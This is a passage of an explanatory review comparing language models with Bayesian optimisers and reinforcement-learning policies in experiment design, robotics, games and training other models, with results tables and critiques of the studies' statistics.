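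The problems were textbook test functions, four simulated reactions, and three tasks from LCBench, a collection of problems in tuning neural networks. Language models' training data includes the textbook functions. Initially, Sara and LLAMBO could solve functions such as Ackley on the first attempt, because Ackley's optimum is at the centre of the range. The researchers therefore renamed the settings, rescaled every range to run from 0 to 1, moved each optimum by up to a quarter of the range, and ran Sara in a folder with a random name. Sara was given a description of each reaction and tuning task, but not of the textbook functions.

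The table gives the median regret at the end of the campaign for eight of the twelve single-goal problems. For the reactions, regret is in percentage points of yield.

| Problem | Trials | Ax | LLAMBO | Centaur | Sara (Opus 4.8) | Sara (GPT-5.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hartmann, 6 settings | 100 | 0.012 | 1.08 | 0.28 | 0.011 | 0.004 |
| Ackley, 10 settings | 150 | 4.3 | 17.4 | 11.7 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
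| Ackley, 20 settings | 200 | 6.5 | 17.7 | 15.1 | 7.4 | 0.8 |
| Suzuki–Miyaura reaction | 40 | 1.3 | 38.6 | 20.5 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Mizoroki–Heck reaction | 40 | 2.3 | 24.6 | 39.0 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Buchwald–Hartwig reaction | 40 | 7.4 | 38.8 | 66.9 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Grignard reaction | 40 | 7.0 | 36.6 | 22.5 | 1.8 | 0.07 |
| LCBench, Dionis data | 80 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 15.6 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

Sara with Opus 4.8 was about level with Ax on the textbook functions, where Sara had no description. Brunzema and colleagues describe Sara as slightly ahead on the 20-setting Ackley function, but its median regret there was higher (worse), at 7.4 against 6.5 for Ax. The middle half of the runs covered almost the same range for both, so the Ackley result is best treated as a tie.

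Sara clearly did best on the reactions. On Buchwald–Hartwig, Ax ended 7.4 points below the best possible yield, LLAMBO 38.8 points below it and Sara only 0.34. However, the yields came from formulas that the researchers wrote to match textbook chemistry. The Buchwald–Hartwig formula peaks at 100°C, a pH of 11.5 and 3% water, and the description given to Sara mentioned dry conditions and a strong base. When the researchers withheld the descriptions, Sara improved at about the same rate as Ax. Sara's lead therefore shows how much a correct hint helps, but a real reaction may have its optimum under conditions that a chemist would not expect from textbooks. Möller and colleagues also point out that the whole evaluation used synthetic and analytical functions.

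### What the surrogate adds

Sara's advantage over LLAMBO on the reactions and tuning tasks probably comes mostly from being able to reason and calculate between trials, rather than from the surrogate. Both had the same model and the same hints about each reaction. Brunzema and colleagues tested the surrogate's contribution by hiding lenz's predictions and proposals from Sara, leaving it the command line and the log of results. This reduced version finished about as well as the full one on these tasks, and it improved faster on two of them. A surrogate is also of little use on the reaction formulas because the best value of each setting depends little on the others, so Sara could do well by adjusting one setting at a time.

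The surrogate did help on the Hartmann and Ackley functions, where the settings interact more. But the reduced version often recognised the disguised function, which complicates the comparison. It identified the function in 10 of 10 runs on Ackley, 4 of 10 on Hartmann, and 3 of 10 on a constrained version of Hartmann. The researchers had moved the optimum, so it could not jump straight there, but it progressed much faster once it had identified the function's general shape. Brunzema and colleagues saw no explicit recognition in runs of the full version. Recognition could still have contributed to GPT-5.5's result on the 20-setting Ackley function, where a quarter of the runs came within 0.006 of the optimum.

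The researchers generated random functions with 4 to 16 settings so that the model could not recognise them. Sara did substantially better with lenz's surrogate than without it at every size. The test somewhat favours the surrogate, because lenz fits a Gaussian process and the functions were sampled from one. It is still the study's best evidence that an optimiser helps when the model has no knowledge or memory to draw on.

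Without the surrogate, Sara often built a substitute, such as simple curves fitted around the best point. On the constrained Hartmann problem, it wrote a Gaussian process and a complete optimisation loop without any numerical library. Its results also varied more from run to run than they did with lenz.

### A change of goal during a run

Brunzema and colleagues also demonstrated a change of goal partway through a campaign. Sara first looked for the language-model training set-up with the lowest error within a limit of 500 units of computation. The user then asked for the whole trade-off between error and computation, from 200 to 700 units. Sara made computation a second goal, entered the new limits and switched to an acquisition function for two goals. All the earlier results remained usable because lenz had recorded error and computation for every trial.

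This was a single demonstration on a formula, so it shows that Sara can make such a change but not how reliably. A specialist could make the same changes by hand in a conventional program. The main benefit is that the user needs only a sentence of ordinary language, as in the yield campaign.

### Mistakes in using the optimiser

Several of Sara's instructions exist because early versions made mistakes. Sometimes Sara left every decision to lenz, which made Sara an expensive form of plain Bayesian optimisation. Sometimes it wrote a loop to run successive trials without reflecting between them. It also relied on the surrogate when there were too few results to support it, ignored useful hints in the description, and recorded lenz's predictions as observations.

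Recording a prediction as an observation is silent misuse, because lenz accepts any predicted yield that has the same format as a measured one. In a Gaussian process, entering the predicted value leaves the prediction at that setting unchanged but removes nearly all the uncertainty about it. The optimiser is then unlikely to propose that setting, even though nobody has tested it. lenz deliberately does the same for trials in progress, filling in a provisional outcome so that it does not propose the same setting twice. It replaces that outcome when the real one arrives, but a prediction that Sara has recorded as an observation stays in the log.

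Brunzema and colleagues report that relying on a poor surrogate, disregarding hints and recording predictions were rare, and that forbidding them worked, but they give no counts. Looping was harder to stop. Models trained for programming tend to use few turns, and Sara still sometimes put many calls into one script. The researchers suggest that only a software restriction could fully prevent this. Möller and colleagues' tests of scripts suggest that looping is not always a mistake, but a bare loop has no alarm like the one in the yield campaign's script.

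Sara also tended to keep the pattern of calls it adopted early in a run. If it began by relying on `suggest`, for example, it seldom used `predict` or `score` later. Brunzema and colleagues think this limits the range of strategies it tries, but its call records do not show whether it made the results worse.

### Centaur and the autoresearch comparison

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) reports less favourable results for language models. The test problem was autoresearch, a project by the researcher Andrej Karpathy in which a language model edits the code that trains a much smaller one. The goal is to reduce the smaller model's error in predicting text, measured in bits per byte.

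Ferreira and colleagues compared nine methods for tuning 14 settings from the training code, such as the number of layers and the learning rates. Four methods were conventional, four relied on a language model, and the ninth was Centaur. Each method had 24 hours of training time on one graphics processor, in five-minute trials, and ran three times. The main language model was Qwen3.5 27B, with its reasoning mode switched off.

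Centaur's optimiser is CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that works without a surrogate. CMA-ES keeps a probability distribution over promising settings, described by a centre, an overall width and a covariance matrix, which records how the settings should vary together. It draws each trial from this distribution, then moves and reshapes the distribution according to the results. In about 30% of trials, chosen at random, Centaur gives the language model the centre, width and covariance matrix, along with CMA-ES's proposal, the five best results and the last 20 trials. The language model can replace the proposal, and in the experiments it nearly always did. CMA-ES uses the outcome to update its distribution in either case.

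In one trial, CMA-ES proposed processing 61 pieces of text at a time. The language model changed this to 64, because powers of two suit the hardware, and chose a form of attention that needs less memory. The result was the best so far in that run. CMA-ES can find such settings only by trial and error.

The table shows the average error over three runs. The configuration from which every method started had an error of about 0.991.

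| Method | Error (bits per byte) | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 17% |
| Centaur with Qwen3.5 27B | 0.9763 | 15% |
| TPE (conventional) | 0.9768 | 11% |
| Opus 4.6 editing the code | 0.9770 | 5% |
| SMAC (conventional) | 0.9778 | 36% |
| CMA-ES alone | 0.9785 | 16% |
| Qwen3.5 27B editing the code | 0.9814 | 12% |
| LLAMBO with Qwen3.5 27B | 0.9862 | 48% |
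| Random search | 0.9873 | 56% |
| Qwen3.5 27B choosing the 14 settings | 0.9904 | 1% |

A trial that runs out of memory crashes and yields no usable result. LLAMBO's language model had the record of earlier crashes, but its trials crashed almost as often as randomly chosen ones. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that small and mid-sized language models have trouble keeping track of a long search. When Qwen chose the 14 settings directly, only 1% of trials ran out of memory, but it stayed in a narrow region of the search space and had the worst score in the table.

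Some differences are too small to rank the methods. Centaur with Qwen beat TPE by 0.0005, while the standard deviation of TPE's three runs was 0.0019. Ferreira and colleagues write that Opus 4.6 editing the code still falls short of TPE, but the gap is only 0.0002. Centaur with Opus 4.6 beat TPE by 0.0029, which is more convincing, though it too comes from three runs.

It is also unclear how the language model helps Centaur. In the only run with a reported count, it chose 32% of the trials and produced 25% of the improvements, so its choices were no more likely to set a new record than those of CMA-ES. They may have helped indirectly, by shifting CMA-ES's sampling towards better regions. Past some point, giving the language model more control made the results worse. When Qwen3.5 27B chose 80% of the trials, the error rose to 0.9902, much higher than with CMA-ES alone, although this figure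 comes from only two runs.

### Why Centaur did worse in Sara's tests

In Sara's tests, Centaur did poorly on most problems and ended 66.9 points below the best yield on Buchwald–Hartwig. These results cannot be due to a weak language model, because Centaur used Opus 4.8 there and had done well with the much smaller Qwen.

The number of trials is a more likely explanation. The autoresearch runs allowed about 340 trials for 14 settings, or 24 per setting, while the reaction campaigns allowed 40 trials for six settings, or fewer than seven per setting. Sara could use its knowledge of the reaction starting with the first trial. In Centaur, CMA-ES ran alone for the first ten trials, and the language model then had about nine of the remaining 30. CMA-ES also had few results from which to learn the shape of its cloud.

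The starting points may matter too. In autoresearch, every method began with a configuration that already worked. In the Buchwald–Hartwig simulation, most of the range gives almost no product, and 40 trials spread evenly over it typically found a yield of only about 11%. Neither study separates the effect of the starting point from that of the budget. Running Centaur on the reactions for several hundred trials would be a simple way to separate the two.

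### Shuffled results

A language model can do well in these tests because it learns from the results or because its training already covered the subject well. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, devised a way to tell these two explanations apart. They asked language models to find genes that strongly affect a cell when switched off, for example by changing its production of the immune signal interleukin-2. The results came from existing datasets covering more than 18,000 genes. In each of five rounds, the model picked 128 genes and received their results.

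In a second version, the researchers shuffled the results, so that each gene came with another gene's outcome. A model that learned from the results should have done worse with the shuffled ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found an average of 59.4 of the 654 relevant genes for interleukin-2 with the true results and 57.6 with the shuffled ones. On three of the five datasets it found slightly more with the shuffled results. Two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2 7B, did not do consistently worse with the shuffled results either.

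Picking 640 genes at random would find about 23 of the 654. Claude's knowledge therefore more than doubled the number it found in this dataset, but the results of its experiments did not measurably increase that number.

The paper's other main claim, that conventional methods consistently beat language models, has weaker support. The Gaussian process optimiser found 147.8 relevant genes for interleukin-2, far more than Claude did. On the other four datasets, the optimiser found between 22 and 30, no better than picking at random. Claude beat both conventional methods on three of those four.

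The shuffling test also has limits. Its three models are now old, had no tools for analysing data, and had only four opportunities in five rounds to use what they had learned. The current model in the dye-mixing campaigns had no knowledge of the dyes, so it must have used the results to match its targets. Repeating the shuffling test with a current model that can run code would be a more direct check.

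### Language models without an optimiser

In *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?*, Cissé, Cooper and colleagues (2026) report stronger evidence for language models on their own. They tested BORA, a hybrid of a language model and a Bayesian optimiser. The language model chooses the opening experiments, and the optimiser normally chooses the ones after that. When progress stalls and the surrogate is uncertain, the language model either proposes experiments itself or picks the best of the optimiser's candidates.

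The main problem was to find a mixture of ten ingredients that produces hydrogen quickly under light. The outcomes came from a statistical model of 1,027 real experiments, and the highest possible rate in the model was 28.37 micromoles per hour. In each campaign, a method could run 150 experiments in batches of ten, and the researchers repeated each campaign 20 times.

On average, Bayesian optimisation alone reached 11.6, BORA with OpenAI's o3 model reached 25.3, and o3 alone reached 26.2. With gpt-5, BORA did better than the language model alone, averaging 25.1 against 21.3. The best results came from o3 working alone and choosing one experiment at a time. It averaged 27.0 and found the optimum in 15 of 20 runs, compared with 2 of 20 for BORA. In a simulated game of pétanque, where the task is to throw a ball as close as possible to a target, o3 alone scored 99.5 out of 100, BORA 98.2 and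 Bayesian optimisation alone 52.6.

The optimiser added so little partly because many of its mixtures produced almost no hydrogen. Three of the ten ingredients were dyes, all of which reduced hydrogen production. After a few bad results, the language model could conclude that dyes in general were harmful, but the optimiser treated each dye as an unrelated setting and had to learn about them separately.

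The optimiser was also a fairly weak baseline, because it spent its first 50 experiments on random mixtures, nearly all of them useless. But o3 still did better when both methods started from the same 50 well-spread mixtures, reaching 24.6 while the optimiser reached 12.0. Cissé and colleagues acknowledge that other versions of Bayesian optimisation might do better.

The study also describes a run in which Gemini 2.5 Flash repeatedly failed to write its opening experiments in the required format. The software substituted random experiments and continued the campaign. The run ended at 9.25, compared with an average of 20.7 for the same model, and the researchers found the cause by reading the log.

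Tools can improve or worsen a language model's performance. *When Do LLMs Improve Bayesian Optimization?* (2025) compared language models with and without tools on two kinds of design problem. On molecules, reasoning models without tools failed because they handled the text notation for chemical structures badly. Adding chemistry software and a statistical filter solved this problem. On short protein sequences of four amino acids, models without tools did very well, and agents with tools did worse because they relied on the tools too heavily. Sara's instructions are meant to prevent this over-reliance.

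### Optimiser tools in late 2026

In *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (October 2026), Chen, Tan and colleagues tested tools modelled on Sara's with a newer language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Their benchmark has 77 tasks in five areas: textbook functions, neural-network tuning, database tuning, chip layout and molecule design. The basic agent can write and run Python but has no ready-made optimiser. It beat the same model without Python in all five areas, and the best conventional optimiser in every area except database tuning. TuRBO, a Bayesian optimiser that concentrates on a region it expands or shrinks depending on its progress, did best there.

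Chen and colleagues then gave the agent the optimiser tools on eight tasks. On their scale from 0 to 1, the agent averaged 0.589 with Python alone, 0.574 when it could also request proposals from a Gaussian process optimiser, and 0.538 with the full set of tools for predictions, scores, diagnostics and reconfiguration. The optimiser by itself scored 0.457.

The effect varied greatly between tasks. Access to proposals raised the score on one database task from 0.503 to 0.680 and lowered it on another from 0.460 to 0.315. With only eight tasks and such varied results, the averages are weak evidence that the tools do harm, but better evidence against assuming that more tools will help.

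The results are also compatible with Brunzema and colleagues' test without the surrogate. Two of the eight tasks were textbook functions with no description, and on these the proposals raised the average from 0.538 to 0.598. The proposals lowered the average from 0.606 to 0.566 on the six tasks with meaningful descriptions. In both studies, the optimiser helped most where the language model had no knowledge to use, although two tasks are too few to confirm the pattern.

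Even with the full set of tools, the agent used Python alone in 35% of rounds. On a chip-layout task, the basic agent fitted a simple linear model to past layouts and used it to construct new ones, which raised its score from 0.551 after the first trial to 0.676. Chen and colleagues suggest that such custom analysis can suit a task better than a fixed Gaussian process.

### Why the results differ

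The age of the models explains part of the disagreement. In an earlier study by Cissé and colleagues, GPT-4o mini alone levelled off at a low rate of hydrogen production, and the hybrid did better. With o3, the language model alone did at least as well as the hybrid. A model's ability also affects how well it uses an optimiser. Sara did worse on the 10-setting Ackley function with the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 than with larger Claude models, but the difference was smaller on tasks with a description.

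Recent models still do not reliably beat a conventional optimiser. Chen and colleagues gave seven of them one task from each of five areas, without optimiser tools. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 0.591, just ahead of the much cheaper DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 0.584. The Gaussian process optimiser averaged 0.493, but it did badly on the molecule task. On the other four tasks it averaged 0.530, and only GPT-6 Astra did better, with 0.579. The ranking is rough because there was only one task per area.

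Prior knowledge probably explains more of the disagreement than the models' age does. On six practical tasks, Chen and colleagues' agent averaged 0.595 when it could see the names of the task and its settings, and 0.465 when they were hidden. Adding detailed advice from the field to the names lowered the average to 0.569, because the advice helped on some tasks and misled the agent on others.

Cissé and colleagues found that the same knowledge can help early and do harm later. They gave BORA with gpt-5 their own 2020 paper on the hydrogen reaction. After 25 experiments, the best rate averaged 18.5, compared with 7.5 without the paper. After 150 experiments, it averaged 21.8, compared with 25.1 without the paper. The likely reason is that the paper led BORA to use too little salt. The paper reported only a small benefit from salt, which was dropped from the mixture, but later experiments showed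 that the best mixtures contain it. BORA's best mixtures had about a third as much salt when it was given the paper, and its optimiser did not correct this in time.

Deliberately false advice did more damage, reducing the final average for BORA with o3 from 25.3 to 20.8. In most runs, the system identified from the results that the advice was wrong, but in one it kept adding dyes until the end.

The effect of memorised answers is harder to assess. They may have helped with the textbook functions, including those in Chen and colleagues' benchmark, and a language model with web search could find the 2020 paper on the hydrogen reaction. Memorised answers probably do not explain the pétanque result, because no publication gives solutions for that simulation. The language model could use general physics there, but it would also have that knowledge in a real experiment.

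Because knowledge helps most at the start, which method wins also depends on how long the campaign is and how it is scored. Chen and colleagues base 70% of their score on average progress throughout the campaign, so a good start raises the score. Brunzema and colleagues use final regret, which doesn't depend on how early the progress was made. An optimiser that catches up by the last trial can therefore score poorly in the first study and well in the second.

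This suggests using the language model first and the optimiser later, as the Transient rule in the previous section does. Chen and colleagues tried this on four tasks. An agent that handed over to TuRBO after the opening trials scored 0.570, and one that stayed in charge throughout scored almost the same, 0.569. TuRBO without the agent's opening trials scored 0.475. The choice of optimiser also mattered, since handing over to a standard Gaussian process optimiser gave only 0.524.

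## Experiments with language models and reinforcement learning

Researchers can compare an optimiser and a language model directly because both can propose the next experiment. A language model and a trained reinforcement learning policy usually do different jobs. The language model chooses what a robot or game character does next, and the policy controls the movements. Experiments that combine them therefore mostly test how they work together, such as how the language model picks a skill and when it should override one. In other studies, the language model uses a whole training run as a tool.

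### Choosing a skill that is likely to work

Google researchers built SayCan in 2022 because a language model may suggest a sensible step that a robot can't carry out. A kitchen robot using SayCan has a fixed list of skills, each with a short description such as "pick up the sponge". When somebody tells the robot about a spilled drink, the language model scores each description by how well it continues the plan. A second model, trained by reinforcement learning, uses the camera image to estimate how likely each skill is to succeed from the robot's current position. SayCan multiplies the two numbers, runs the skill with the highest product, and repeats this for the next step.

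If the sponge is in another room, "pick up the sponge" may score 0.6 with the language model but have only a 0.2 chance of success, for a combined score of 0.12. "Go to the counter" may score 0.3 and have a 0.9 chance, for a combined score of 0.27, so the robot goes to the counter. Once it is there, picking up the sponge is more likely to succeed and can become the best choice.

The rule depends on accurate estimates of success. If the second model estimated the chance of picking up the sponge at 0.5 instead of 0.2, the product would be 0.30 and the robot would grasp at nothing. Many later systems leave out this estimate and give the language model only a written description of each skill.

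### Four policies in a team game

In *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games*, Hösch, Sestini and colleagues (2026) tested such a system at the games company Electronic Arts. In their game, two teams of two fight over a zone. A team wins by holding the zone for eight seconds in total, and loses half its progress whenever one of its players dies. If neither team wins within a minute, the game is a draw.

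Gemma 3 27B, a 27-billion-parameter language model, directed both players on one team. About twice a second, it received a short description of the game, with labels such as "LOW" for health, and returned two numbers that selected a skill for each player. The four skills were moving to the zone, fighting visible enemies, defending the zone from inside, and retreating to pick up health. Each skill was a small neural network that the researchers had trained separately for 10 million steps, with its own reward. A skill acted 12.5 times a second, or about six times between the language model's decisions.

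One opponent was a behaviour tree, a set of hand-written rules in a fixed order of priority. The other was a single policy that had learned the whole game in 30 million training steps. Each pair of teams played 1,000 games.

| Matchup | First team won | Second team won | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with skills against hand-written rules | 46.4% | 51.5% | 2.1% |
| Language model with skills against single policy | 67.0% | 19.2% | 13.8% |
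| Hand-written rules against single policy | 72.2% | 16.8% | 11.0% |

The difference between the language model and the rules was not significant, but this doesn't show that they are statistically equivalent, as Hösch and colleagues claim. With 1,000 games, the rules could plausibly be anywhere from 1 percentage point behind the language model to 11 points ahead.

Both teams in the match used the same four kinds of behaviour, but the rule-based players hit with 96% of their shots, compared with 32% for the language model's players. The teams therefore probably differed in how they aimed and moved as well as in their choice of skills, and the language model's choices may have been better than the result suggests.

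The single policy lost most of its games even though its players made about two kills per death, compared with 0.9 for the language model's players and 0.4 for the rules' players. Hösch and colleagues take this as a sign that coordination matters in this game. The reward may also help explain the losses. In training, a kill earned 3 points and a win earned 10, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step. At 12.5 steps a second, a win 20 seconds away was worth only about 0.8 points, so the training favoured killing over winning. A better reward might have produced a much stronger single policy.

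Fifteen people also played against all three teams, with 90 games against each. The language model's team won 25.6% of these games, the rule-based team 13.3% and the single-policy team 1.1%. Nine of the fifteen people found the language model's players the most human-like, and only one chose the rule-based players. Several noticed that the rule-based players always went for health at the same point. People can learn to exploit this, which may be why the language model's team did better than the rule-based team against people but not in their direct match.

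### Why the language model did not beat the rules

Hösch and colleagues suggest three causes, none of which they tested. One is that the language model's prompt included each player's current skill, but not how long the skill had been running or whether it was making progress, so a player stuck behind a wall could look the same to the model as one that had just set off.

Gemma also sometimes switched skills too early. Because it chose a skill every half second, it could call a player back to fight just before the player reached the zone. Unlike the planner in the theory of options, it had no estimates of the value of continuing or switching, and its instructions were to answer instantly without reasoning.

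Finally, a switch could leave a player in a situation that never occurred in the next skill's training. Each skill was trained in its own practice scene, against simplified opponents. For example, a defending skill that always starts practice with the player in good health may do badly when it takes over from a lost fight. Setting a minimum running time for each skill, and training each skill from the points where the others stop, would help show which of these problems matters most.

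Small tests with simulated robots suggest that language models work more slowly and fail more often when they get poor feedback. In RoboColiseum, language models control the robots through a shared program. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 described the results in *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. When the testers stopped reporting how far each movement had missed its target, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%. The average number of decisions rose from 16.7 to 35.6, and the average time from 33 to 58 minutes. When the testers removed the record of past actions, the robot put a block in a box in two of four layouts, down from all four. In both failures, it picked up the block, then kept repeating the same unsuccessful movement.

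### Skills and single actions

A skill saves the language model many small decisions but takes away fine control. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in NetHack, a dungeon game with more than 50 levels in which one mistake can end a run. They gave 14 language models three sets of controls: single game commands, a library of 78 skills, or both. The skills, such as exploring or fighting at close range, were Python programs rather than policies trained by reinforcement learning, but the language model calls both in the same way.

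| Controls | Progress through the game | Deepest level reached | Language-model cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single commands | 0.69% | 1.19 | $4.35 |
| Skills and single commands | 1.88% | 2.79 | $1.36 |
| Skills only | 1.98% | 2.88 | $0.59 |

The skills nearly tripled progress, though even the best average was under 2% of the game. They also cut the number of calls to the language model to about a fifth. The average costs depend heavily on the most expensive models, but the models also processed 74% less text, which suggests a saving too.

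Adding single commands to the skills more than doubled the cost and did not increase progress on average. The commands were useful when no skill did what was needed. In one game, GPT-5 was trapped in a vault whose guard wanted it to drop its gold, which no skill could do. After several useless calls, GPT-5 dropped the gold with single commands, walked out and went back to the exploring skill. In another game, the skill for attacking from a distance returned without doing anything, so GPT-5 threw the javelin with a single command. When the researchers removed whole families of skills from the library, a model that still had single commands generally lost less than one that had only skills.

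Cupiał and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train two small language models to make the choices in the game. After the same number of training updates, the depth they reached had improved 7.2 times as much with skills as with single commands. This fits the theory that fewer decisions make a task easier to learn. However, each skill carries out many commands, so each update with skills also covered more of the game.

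### Learning what a skill can do

SayCan's designers fixed the list of skills in advance. More recent robots often use a vision-language-action model, a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. Any sentence can then serve as a skill, but it is hard to know which ones work. *Adapting Generalist Robot Policies with Semantic Reinforcement Learning* (Bhatia, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that could not follow "put the hammer on the plate and pick up the mushroom". The task had too many parts, and the policy often confused the hammer with other objects. "Move down and grasp" worked because it is simple and does not mention the hammer.

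SARL learns from experience which instructions work. At each step, a model that reads images and text proposes a few instructions. A learned value function estimates how much each would help to complete the task, and SARL picks those with higher estimates more often. The robot's policy carries out the chosen instruction, and SARL uses the outcome to improve its estimates. Like SayCan, SARL combines a language model's suggestions with a separate estimate of what will succeed, but SARL's estimate comes from trying instructions on the current task.

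On four multi-step tasks with a real robot arm, SARL learned in fewer than 100 attempts. It outperformed a model that chose the instructions itself with a record of past attempts in its input. These measurements are rough because each is based on ten trials. In simulation, SARL improved the policy on five of ten long tasks, and no method tested could solve four of the other five. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that the unaided model could break a task into sensible steps but could not predict how the policy would respond to a particular instruction.

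A language model can also help create new skills. In *HERAKLES*, Carta, Gaven and colleagues (2025) train a language model and a low-level policy together in Crafter, a survival game. A separate estimator predicts how likely the policy is to reach each goal. The language model can choose only goals with a high predicted chance of success, whereas SayCan would just lower the score of an unlikely skill.

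Suppose making a pickaxe requires collecting wood and then building a table. At first, the language model must call for each step in turn. When the whole sequence succeeds, HERAKLES joins the recorded movements into one example of making a pickaxe and trains the policy on it. Once the policy can make a pickaxe reliably, the language model can use "make a pickaxe" as a single skill when working towards something harder. HERAKLES also discounts later rewards for every decision the language model makes, which favours long skills over many short ones.

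The method needs a ready-made list of goals, a program that recognises when each has been reached, and complex goals that build on simple ones. A game has all three, but a kitchen or a laboratory often does not. The estimator can also be wrong, and if it rates a useful skill too low, the language model cannot choose that skill.

### Supervising a policy movement by movement

In the systems described so far, the language model picks a skill, and the skill controls the robot's movements. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic gave language models more control. A vision-language-action model called MolmoAct proposed each movement of a simulated robot arm, and the language model could accept, change or replace it.

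On 40 kitchen tasks from a standard benchmark, the language models completed between 0% and 5.5% of tasks when they moved the arm by themselves. Every model did much better with MolmoAct's proposals, but MolmoAct without a supervisor did better than any of the combinations. Claude Mythos Preview, which had the highest overall score in the study, was a worse supervisor here than the older Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 because it replaced too many good proposals.

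Berman and colleagues then made three new tasks that MolmoAct could not complete alone. The strongest language models helped a little on these. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 accepted fewer proposals than on the familiar tasks, which suggests that they detected when the policy was failing. The older Opus 4 and 4.1 accepted proposals at about the same rate whether or not the policy was competent. The size of the benefit is uncertain because there were only three tasks, all from similar scenes.

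Supervision can hurt on familiar tasks and help on new ones because a supervisor has more successes to spoil when the policy already performs well. Suppose a policy completes 90% of tasks and a supervisor rescues half of the failures, which adds 5 percentage points. The supervisor cancels this gain if it also spoils about 5.6% of the tasks that the policy would have completed. On tasks where the policy always fails, the supervisor cannot lower the success rate. A language model that oversees a good policy should therefore rarely intervene, and it needs a way to recognise unfamiliar tasks.

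Small additions to the language model's input often helped more than extra images. A cursor that identified the object at a chosen point and gave its distance raised Mythos Preview's success on ten arm tasks from 6% to 32%. Depth maps of the whole image made little difference.

### The humanoid test

Berman and colleagues also tested language models on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. No model could get it to stand up from the floor without a trained policy, even when the models controlled the joints directly and the researchers paused the simulation to wait for their replies. Balancing such a robot in real time takes about 83 commands a second, and the models could produce at most 0.4.

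Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a November test of newer models on the same robot, with ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised every task five times and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting.

If a trained controller handles balance and walking, a high score on such a test shows that the language model plans and uses skills well. If the model controls the joints through its own code, a high score shows that it has solved a problem that no model solved in the earlier tests. In both cases, the score measures the language model and its controls together.

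Language models are catching up with the specialised policies they were meant to direct. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second on an index of robot control, ahead of every system designed to control robots. Playground, which sells robot evaluations, also notes that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. In RoboColiseum a month earlier, four slightly older language models beat specialised policies at following instructions and understanding space, but all four trailed a specialised policy at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. One of the language models recognised a pot but gripped it awkwardly until the testers told it to hold the handles.

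### Language models that run the training

A language model can also use reinforcement learning by starting a training run and using the result. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents do this when training another, much smaller language model. Each agent got one of four untuned models, one benchmark to improve it on, internet access, and ten hours on one powerful graphics processor. The seven benchmarks covered mathematics, science, programming, calling software functions, creative writing and health advice. The agent chose the data and the training method itself.

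The main choice was between supervised fine-tuning, where the small model learns to reproduce example answers that someone else wrote, and reinforcement learning, where it writes its own answers and receives a reward for good ones.

Every agent used supervised fine-tuning as its main method. Only Claude agents used reinforcement learning; Claude Sonnet 4.6 used it in 33% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 in 3%. They always used it after an initial round of fine-tuning, on tasks where a program could check the answers. Most agents spent their effort improving the data and settings, and some wrote up to ten versions of the same fine-tuning script.

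| What was tested | Average score |
|---|---|
| Small models without training | 7.5% |
| Small models without training, with worked examples in the prompt | 18.1% |
| Small models trained by Sonnet 4.6 | 16.4% |
| Small models trained by Opus 4.6, the best agent | 23.2% |
| The developers' own tuned versions | 51.1% |

Most of the best agent's lead over worked examples comes from the function-calling benchmark, where the models trained by Opus 4.6 scored 75.9% and untrained models given worked examples scored 1.7%. The trained models scored lower than the untrained ones on school mathematics (41.0% against 45.0%) and programming (24.7% against 31.5%). The agents could not add examples to the test prompts because the format was fixed. A user without that restriction might do nearly as well on several of these tasks without training, which would be much cheaper.

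An agent can still beat a professional team at one narrow task. An agent based on GPT-5.1 Codex Max raised a small Gemma model to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's tuned version. Google had tuned its version for many uses, while the agent only needed to improve function calling.

These scores are old. They rose from 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, to 23.2% for Opus 4.6 within about six months, and several generations of models have followed. The benchmark's public leaderboard covers newer agents and is also the source for Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page. The March results are therefore more useful for showing how agents chose their methods than for showing what current agents can achieve.

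### Whether avoiding reinforcement learning was a mistake

The agents chose the wrong method if reinforcement learning would have produced better models within the ten hours. Rank and colleagues did not run the same agents with each method, so their results cannot show whether it would have. Starting with fine-tuning makes sense, however, because untrained models often fail by putting the answer in the wrong format, and a modest number of examples can correct this. Rank and colleagues expect such basic training to be enough for a score of about 30%, higher than any agent achieved.

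Reinforcement learning also works poorly when the model almost never succeeds. The Claude agents used a method called GRPO, in which the small model writes several answers to the same question. Training then makes the answers scoring above the group's average more likely. If every answer is wrong, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing from that question.

Before training, the small models correctly answered 20.4% of the school mathematics questions but only 1.7% of the questions from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. If all the questions in a set were equally hard, a group of eight answers would contain at least one correct answer 84% of the time for school mathematics and 13% of the time for AIME, so most of the computation on AIME would be wasted. Fine-tuning first is worthwhile because raising the AIME success rate from 1.7% to 5% would increase the share of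 groups with a correct answer to about 34%.

Time was another constraint. In one experiment, Opus 4.5 started fine-tuning a small model on about 203,000 programming examples. The training hit a time limit after almost six hours, when it was 38% complete. Finishing would have taken nearly 15 hours, and the agent had only ten. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, then used 30,000 for a final version, and raised the small model's score from 0% to 37.3%. Reinforcement learning is more complicated and would have been even slower, because the small model has to write many answers between updates, so an agent that misjudges the length of a simple training run by several hours has good reason to avoid it.

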